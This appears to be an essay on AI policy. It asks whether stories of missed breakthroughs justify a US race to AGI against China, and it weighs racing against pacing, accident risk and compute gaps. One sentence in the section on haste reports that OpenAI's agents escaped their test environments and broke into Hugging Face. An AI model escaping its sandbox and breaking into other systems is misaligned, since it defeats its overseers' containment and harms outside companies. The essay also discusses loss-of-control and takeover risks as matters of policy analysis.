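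The same comparison can support a warning against racing for dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write that companies are already paying for several "AI Manhattan Projects". But they argue that a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would tempt its rivals to sabotage its data centres, by hacking or even bombing. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it could deter such attempts. They want countries to compete in AI chips and military AI, but a race to AGI like the one the commission proposed is close to what they expect rivals to sabotage.

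Hendrycks and colleagues also tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of harnessing atomic power "moonshine" in 1933, and how Szilard read his remarks the next day and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford was wrong, but he had good reason for his view. The nuclear reactions known at the time used up far more energy than they released, and chemists didn't discover fission until 1938. Neither he nor his country lost anything to a rival because of the remark. The story shows that leading experts can miss what is coming, but it can't show that governments should hurry.

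### Google and the transformer

The AI industry has its own missed-breakthrough story. In 2017 eight Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, a neural network design that lets a model relate every word in a passage to every other. Nearly all of today's leading language models use it. OpenAI built its models on the transformer and released ChatGPT in November 2022, before Google had opened a comparable chatbot to the general public.

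Pesce tells the most damning version of the story in *And Then There Were Two*. All eight researchers left Google, and several founded AI companies. According to Pesce, Google's lab DeepMind had a working chatbot a year before ChatGPT, but Google blocked its release for fear of disrupting the search business. In 2024 Google paid nearly $3 billion to bring back one of the eight, Noam Shazeer, who left for OpenAI about two years later.

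Google's co-founder Sergey Brin accepts much of the criticism. In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, Brin (2025) told a Stanford audience that the company "for sure messed up" by investing too little and not taking AI seriously enough. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* reports that he thought Google had been "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things". He admired OpenAI for going ahead.

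Google began using a transformer model in its search engine in 2019 and demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021. But it put off releasing a chatbot to the public and spending heavily on much larger models.

Google's decision to hold back its chatbot was reasonable. In November 2022, Meta withdrew the public demo of Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days because it produced convincing nonsense. Google's February 2023 advertisement for its chatbot contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Unlike Google, OpenAI had no search engine whose reputation a chatbot's mistakes could damage.

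Google's low investment is harder to defend, at least after 2020. OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that year how much a language model could gain from size alone, and Google had the money, the researchers and its own AI chips to do the same. The case for a huge investment was much weaker in 2017, and Brin's "eight years ago" probably reflects some hindsight.

Google could perhaps have kept the design secret, but secrecy might not have protected it for long. Researchers elsewhere had published the central idea, attention, in 2014, and many were looking for better ways to process language.

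In late 2026 Google hardly looks like a company that lost. Fortune (2026) was already describing a resurgence in February, when Alphabet was worth $3.9 trillion. Alphabet's results for July to September, in billions of dollars, come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026):

| | Third quarter of 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 127.58 | up 25% |
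| Search and related revenue | 63.35 | up 12% |
| Cloud computing revenue | 30.71 | up 103% |
| Operating income | 40.58 | up 30% |
| Net income | 26.47 | down 24% |

Alphabet's net income fell by $8.51 billion, mainly because of its shareholdings. It lost $8.66 billion on them after gaining $10.73 billion a year earlier, a swing of $19.39 billion. Google's Gemini app has reached 1 billion users, and Alphabet's chief executive said AI had helped searches grow at their fastest rate in five years.

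Google's advertising business shows some signs of strain. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that clicks on Google's advertisements rose 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months. Google also showed 14% fewer advertisements on partner sites. These problems are modest for a company that supposedly missed the most important technology of its time.

The delay still hurt Google. With an earlier chatbot, it might have won many of the customers who went to OpenAI, although nobody can say how many. Google recovered because it already had most of what it needed, including its own chips and a very profitable business to pay for them. The AI boom also brought it cloud customers, and its cloud division's operating income roughly tripled in a year, to $11.12 billion. Kodak had no comparable way to profit from digital cameras.

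### What influence can be shown

Al Olama's account of his own government's policy is better evidence that the stories influence policy than most speeches are. According to the business school IMD, he told a Dubai audience that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had taken up AI early because it was willing to learn from past mistakes, and he gave the printing press as his example. As the minister responsible, he presumably knew what his colleagues had discussed. But he was explaining the policy afterwards, and the UAE also had a lot of money to invest and a strong wish to depend less on oil.

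The timing of other stories gives a rough check:

| Story or comparison | Related decision | Which came first |
|---|---|---|
| Al Olama on the printing press, 2023 | The UAE appointed an AI minister in 2017 | The decision |
| Nadella on DEC, September 2025 | Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 | The decision |
| Brin on the transformer, December 2025 | Google merged its two main AI labs in 2023 | The decision |
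| The commission on the Manhattan Project, November 2024 | Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 | The comparison |

The dates show only when the stories are known to have been told, and Nadella may have been thinking about DEC for decades. But a speech made years after a decision is poor evidence that the story caused the decision.

The commissioners made their comparison to the Manhattan Project before Trump issued his order, but they wanted Congress to fund a race to AGI, whereas he told the Department of Energy to build a research system. Removing the order's references to the Manhattan Project would not change any of its instructions. The references may have helped win support for the plan, but there is no sign that they shaped it.

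A decision Trump made in May 2026 is easier to trace. He was due to sign an order on 21 May under which AI companies could submit advanced models for government review before release, but he postponed it at the last moment. Ferguson quotes his explanation to reporters, which came just after he mentioned the lead over China: "We're leading everybody, and I don't want to do anything" to get in the way of that. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which asked some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release.

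This is fairly good evidence that rivalry with China affected a decision about AI, or at least that Trump thought it a good reason to give in public. Politico credited the postponement to opposition from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, who may have had other objections. Trump's explanation was about who was ahead at the time, and he didn't mention anyone who had once refused a technology and lost.

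Aschenbrenner's essay has influenced other researchers, including people who disagree with him. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) examine four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They based one of these, a US government project to build it first, on the writings of Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and concluded that it would be unacceptably dangerous. To succeed, the government would have to stay ahead of other countries without starting a war, keep control of the AI, turn its technical lead into a decisive advantage and prevent anyone from using the project to seize power. Aschenbrenner therefore helped to set the questions his opponents study, though that is different from changing government policy.

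### Whether talk of a race creates one

Some critics of Aschenbrenner think essays like his help create the race they describe. They draw on securitisation theory, from international relations. In this theory, an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and the audience agrees. People then accept measures they would normally reject. For example, road accidents kill far more people than terrorism in most countries, but governments have gone to war over terrorism.

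The political scientist Nathan Sears applied the theory to threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons, the hole in the ozone layer and AI. He concluded in 2023 that governments failed to deal with such threats when the great powers put national survival ahead of humanity's. Aschenbrenner's critics say he encourages this mistake by presenting China, more than AI itself, as the danger. They note that his essay mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times.

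A word count is weak evidence, since Aschenbrenner also wants time to make AI safe. Sears's cases are more useful, but cause and effect could run the other way. Governments that already distrust each other may fail to cooperate and also talk mostly about national security.

Critics argue that once Americans believe China must not win the AI race, an agreement to slow down looks like surrender. In their account, Chinese officials hear that the United States intends to dominate, so they speed up their own work. Americans then point to China's progress as proof that they were right to hurry.

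Ferguson, writing two years after Aschenbrenner, gives examples of what Chinese officials hear. The Trump administration's stated aim is "global AI dominance", and in May 2026 Anthropic urged American policymakers to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Ferguson thinks China's fear of falling behind is rational and might even lead Beijing to seize control of Taiwan's chip industry. Barnett and Scher also list an arms race among the drawbacks of a US national project, and rate the project's risk of war as high.

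The critics have not shown that American talk speeds up Chinese work. To do so, they would need Chinese officials who gave that talk as a reason for a decision. Ferguson comes nearest with an article by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, who called for more research on the risks of frontier technologies and special protection for the country's strategic assets. Chen was clearly worried about the risks, but that doesn't show that China decided to race.

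The effects of American rhetoric are also hard to separate from those of American policy. In October 2022, well before Aschenbrenner's essay, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Losing those chips gives Chinese planners much more reason to respond than an essay does.

People who reject the critics' argument reply that countries and companies would hurry anyway. In July 2017, seven years before the American commission proposed its programme, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Critics answer that this was an ordinary plan for industrial growth and didn't mention a race to AGI. Rivalry over AI is older than the recent American essays and reports, but the plan doesn't show that China was racing to AGI.

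Events can also change the story people tell, as the early years of the atomic bomb suggest. In the autumn of 1945 the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* ran editorials supporting international control of atomic weapons. By early 1950, after the Soviet blockade of Berlin and the first Soviet atomic test, the *Post* supported building the hydrogen bomb. The newspapers may have made the arms race more popular, but they were also reacting to Soviet actions.

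The commercial side of the reply is stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues write that investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade. Nine doublings multiply spending by

2⁹ = 512

Much of that growth came before national leaders talked about a race to AGI. OpenAI put pressure on Google, another Californian company, by winning users. Even Barnett and Scher, who want the world to be able to halt AI development, expect companies to race each other if governments mostly leave them alone. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in that case, as they do for a US national project.

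So companies would very probably build AI quickly without any story about China. The stories can still do harm, because governments can slow companies down, and talk of a race gives them a reason not to. Companies that would benefit from weaker rules also have a reason to encourage such talk, whether or not they believe it. Trump said he held back his original order of May 2026 to protect the American lead, though it would only have set up voluntary reviews.

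## Whether an accurate story would justify racing

If the answer to all four questions about Omar Al Olama's story of the sultan and the printing press were yes, a ruler who knew this would have good reason not to ban the next invention. He would still have to decide how much to spend on it, how soon, and whether to try to get it before anyone else.

### Choices between refusing and racing

The sultan could have started by having a few agents in Venice report every year on what the printers sold and who bought it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly recommend that governments make reducing uncertainty a main goal of AI policy. Such monitoring is inexpensive, but it helps only if there is still time to act on the findings.

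He could also have run a small trial by letting one workshop print dictionaries for five years. Trials work best when a small version behaves like the full one. A van and a borrowed transmitter were enough to test the idea of radar, but Germany's model reactors were too small to show whether a full-sized reactor would run.

Hedged investment means putting moderate sums into several possibilities and keeping the skills to expand whichever one succeeds. Kodak did this around 1990, when it made film, image sensors and drugs. But each possibility may get too little money. Germany paid for uranium research for more than five years and never had a working reactor.

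A fast adopter lets others make the expensive mistakes and then copies what works. Scott Alexander describes China's AI strategy this way in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten. By his account, Chinese planners expect to need about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then, they would accept models a year or two behind America's and try to win by putting them into robots, drones and factories sooner. This strategy fails if the leader can shut followers out, or if a lead of a year or two is enough to decide the race.

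Limits set by agreement need the rival's consent. Rendall and colleagues ask whether inspectors could detect cheating, and whether states would let them look closely enough. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would weaken any limit on computing power. They are more hopeful about joint safety research, because it would make whoever builds superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it.

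A country that is already ahead can slow down without stopping. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls this "pacing". For example, the government could cap the computing power that labs use for research while they continue to supply their existing models.

None of these choices is a refusal, so a story about refusal isn't an argument against them. Anyone who argues for racing has to show that it would do better than the best of these choices.

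### What racing would have to gain

Advocates of racing can reply that ignoring a true alarm is much worse than acting on a false one. A country that races after a false alarm wastes money, but one that gets a decisive weapon after its rivals may lose its independence. So it could make sense to race even if the alarm is probably false.

As a rough calculation, racing pays only if

p × d × V > C + r × H

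where:

- p is the chance that coming late would be decisive
- d is how much racing cuts the chance of coming late
- V is the loss from coming late to a decisive technology
- C is the extra cost of racing
- r is the added chance of a serious accident
- H is the harm the accident would do

If V is 100 and C is 1, and we ignore accidents for now, racing is worthwhile whenever p × d is above 1%. If racing cuts the chance of coming late by 40 percentage points, p only needs to exceed 2.5%. The Americans of 1942 were in roughly this position. Their fear of a German bomb turned out to be a false alarm, but few people who took the danger seriously would have wanted to save the 2 billion dollars by not racing.

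Accidents can reverse the answer, because H may be as large as V or larger. The accident that worries AI researchers most is losing control of a system cleverer than its makers, which would harm the winner of the race as well as the loser. Both of these invented sets of numbers therefore put H at twice V:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance that being late is decisive | 30% | 5% |
| d, cut in the chance of being late | 40% | 20% |
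| V, loss if late | 100 | 100 |
| C, cost of racing | 1 | 1 |
| r, added chance of an accident | 1% | 3% |
| H, harm of an accident | 200 | 200 |
| Expected gain, p × d × V | 12 | 1 |
| Expected cost, C + r × H | 3 | 7 |
| Does racing pay? | yes | no |

In set A, racing would be worthwhile as long as the added chance of an accident stayed below 5.5%. In set B, racing would not be worthwhile even if p were 30%, because the gain would be 0.30 × 0.20 × 100 = 6 and the loss would be 7. Two people can therefore agree on how likely it is that coming late would be decisive and still disagree about racing, because one of them thinks it is more dangerous or less effective.

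Nobody knows the true figures. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers gave at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. But the survey measured opinion about the total danger, and r is only the part that racing adds.

An accurate missed-breakthrough story can help people estimate p and V, because it gives an example of someone who came late and suffered badly. But it is likely to mislead them about d. The sultan in Al Olama's story fell two centuries behind, so almost any effort would have improved his position. A government today is more likely to be choosing between racing and following a few months behind, where racing changes much less.

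The calculation is also too simple in some ways. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could start a war, so the calculation should include the probability of war and the harm it would do. If a rival responds by speeding up, as critics of race talk predict, d shrinks. Haste can also cause delays. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Parrack writes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and that a steadier pace might have been just as fast. He may be right, but a slower lab could have had some of the same problems.

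### When being first is decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination". Aschenbrenner similarly wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with that of nuclear weapons.

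Most technologies don't shift the balance of power toward whoever develops them first. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander points out that Thomas Edison and Karl Benz got rich, but the balance of power did not change, and every developed country now has electricity and cars. He says a country without nuclear weapons has only ordinary bombs, whereas a country without stealth bombers has planes that are a little easier to detect. He thinks AI is like stealth bombers unless it can improve itself so quickly that a small lead becomes an enormous one almost overnight.

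Even the atomic bomb was less decisive than this contrast suggests. Sam Roggeveen argues in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* that having the bomb first mattered a great deal in the Second World War, but that coming second made less difference in the Cold War. During the four years when only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded Berlin. The Americans had few bombs at first and didn't want another war, and a temporary monopoly is worth much less to a government that isn't prepared to use it.

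Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, separates four claims that advocates of an American race tend to run together:

1. AI that gives a decisive strategic advantage is possible.
2. It would be good for the United States to have that advantage first.
3. The United States can build such AI soon enough to justify the investment.
4. Trying to build it is the best policy even after rivals respond.

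He doubts the third claim, partly because the United States failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq against much weaker opponents. Those wars are only loosely comparable, because the Americans were trying to settle who would govern another country, while a decisive AI might only need to disarm one. Some analysts fear that it could find a rival's missile submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon answers that countermeasures could defeat such methods, even against superintelligence, though nobody can test either view in advance.

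How much a lead matters also depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose AI takes over its own research and progress becomes ten times as fast. A three-month lead would then equal 30 months of progress at the old pace, which might well decide a war. But the follower would reach the same point three months later, so the leader would have to use its advantage within that time.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of such a sudden takeoff. They expect AI's large effects to take decades, because businesses and institutions are slow to adopt new methods. If they are right, using AI well matters more than inventing it.

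Computer security doesn't fit their view easily. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes how the company gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. Using it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, China's government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. This example shows how a lead of a few months might matter even without a leap to superintelligence. The advantage is temporary, however, because attackers can't use a flaw once it is repaired.

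Alexander also objects that racing is more dangerous under the same conditions that make being first decisive. If an AI goes from slightly above human level to far beyond it in one night, its makers have no time to find and correct its faults. He criticises people who call AI an ordinary technology when someone raises safety, but insist on winning the race when someone proposes a delay. In the calculation above, anyone who chooses a high p because they expect a sudden takeoff should usually choose a higher r too.

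Aschenbrenner answers that racing now reduces the danger later, because the leader can spend part of its lead on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes the government cares about safety, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be under control. The plan also assumes that China would not go to war first. It could work, but only if the leader chooses to slow down when it seems closest to winning.

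### Who is refusing AI in 2026

China is not ignoring AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. For each open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index.

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models.

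The gap depends on the date, because it grows by a day every day until the next release. Among Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in November, was 64 days behind. The gap seems to be shrinking, although three releases are too few to be sure.

Other estimates are larger. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag by about four months, and Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American labs lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. The estimates may differ because labs have stronger models they haven't released, which Raschka's method can't count.

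China is much further behind in computing capacity. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of the largest Chinese AI sites for the research group Epoch AI. They estimated its power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then worked out how many chips it could run. The result was equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much:

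81,000 × 14 ≈ 1.13 million

The Chinese site therefore has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, or between 3% and 12% if only the Chinese figure is uncertain. National totals are a better guide to a country's overall strength, because it can spread its chips over many sites. The national gap in data-centre power is smaller, with 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States, according to Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*.

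| Measure | Who leads | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best public model, against the best open-weight Chinese one | United States, by 93 days | Raschka |
| Frontier labs | United States, by 6 to 9 months | Freedom Frequency |
| Total AI computing capacity | United States, by 7 times | Freedom Frequency |
| Total AI computing capacity, another estimate | United States, by 9 times | Parrack |
| Power of all data centres | United States, by 2.3 times | Everlyn and colleagues |
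| Electricity generation added since 2020 | China, by about 10 times | Freedom Frequency |

China has fewer good chips because it can't get them. American export controls keep out the best ones, and *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. China's position is closer to that of the Soviet officials in Peter Kyle's story, who wanted microchips but couldn't make enough good ones.

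Chinese firms also compete in ways other than having the best model. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes how they prioritise adoption at home and abroad, partly by releasing models that developers can download and adapt. This strategy is much closer to fast adoption than to a race to AGI, and it has kept China within months of the leaders. The Chinese government may change its policy, and it could have a secret programme that its public statements don't mention.

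If either country is in danger of refusing to use AI, it may be the United States. Wang cites a Stanford survey in which 84% of Chinese people said they were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. Alexander worries about laws such as Colorado's 2024 law, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess its effects every year. But public doubt and yearly assessments fall far short of a ban.

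### Whether a small gap is a reason to hurry

Someone in favour of racing can accept these facts and argue that they make speed more urgent. If China were ignoring AI, the United States could take its time, but with China only months behind, the United States could lose its lead after a short delay. Anthropic makes a version of this argument when it warns that the opportunity to secure a long lead may not last. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument because Chinese models compete with its own, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

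A small gap between rivals strengthens the case for racing because extra effort is more likely to decide which of them is first, which makes d larger. This argument doesn't depend on historical examples. But Anthropic itself warns that close competition would push companies to release models without proper safety checks and make governments reluctant to regulate, so a small gap also raises r.

Extra speed might not widen the gap much, either. Anthropic says Chinese labs have stayed close partly by evading export controls and partly through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If so, a better American model would also give Chinese labs better answers to train on.

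Anthropic proposes tighter controls on chips, measures against distillation and faster adoption of AI in democracies. None of these requires American labs to take more risks with safety, so a government could adopt all of them without racing. These policies could still provoke China, which already has to manage without the best chips.

Alexander compares the size of some of these effects. He estimates that the safety rules under discussion when he wrote would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model. At 2%, a tenfold American advantage in computing would become

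10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 9.8

Selling advanced chips to China, by contrast, could cut the advantage to about twofold, according to an Institute for Progress report that Alexander cites. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has since allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Alexander's estimate covers mild rules, such as publishing a safety policy and testing whether a model can help build biological weapons, and a cap on research would reduce the advantage far more.

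Parrack thinks the United States could stay ahead even then. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart but does research only about 1.9 times as fast, because labs can't run every part of their research at the same time. The lab could therefore slow down considerably before a Chinese rival began to catch up.

If American labs slowed down further, the size of their existing lead would matter. If they progressed a quarter more slowly than Chinese labs for a year, they would lose three months. They would still be three to six months ahead by Wang's estimate, but would have almost no lead left by Raschka's. A government that wanted to try such a slowdown would need a better measure of the gap than it has now.

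Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate. If four American labs shared the country's ninefold advantage equally, each would still have 2.25 times as much as a single Chinese project, a smaller margin than 3.5. The objection becomes much more serious if export controls also fail.

If China can steal a finished model, it can take most of the American lead however fast the Americans went, so money spent on security might protect that lead better than money spent on speed. Parrack thinks AI labs are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign government, and he cites a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND as support. He thinks pacing would give the labs time to improve.
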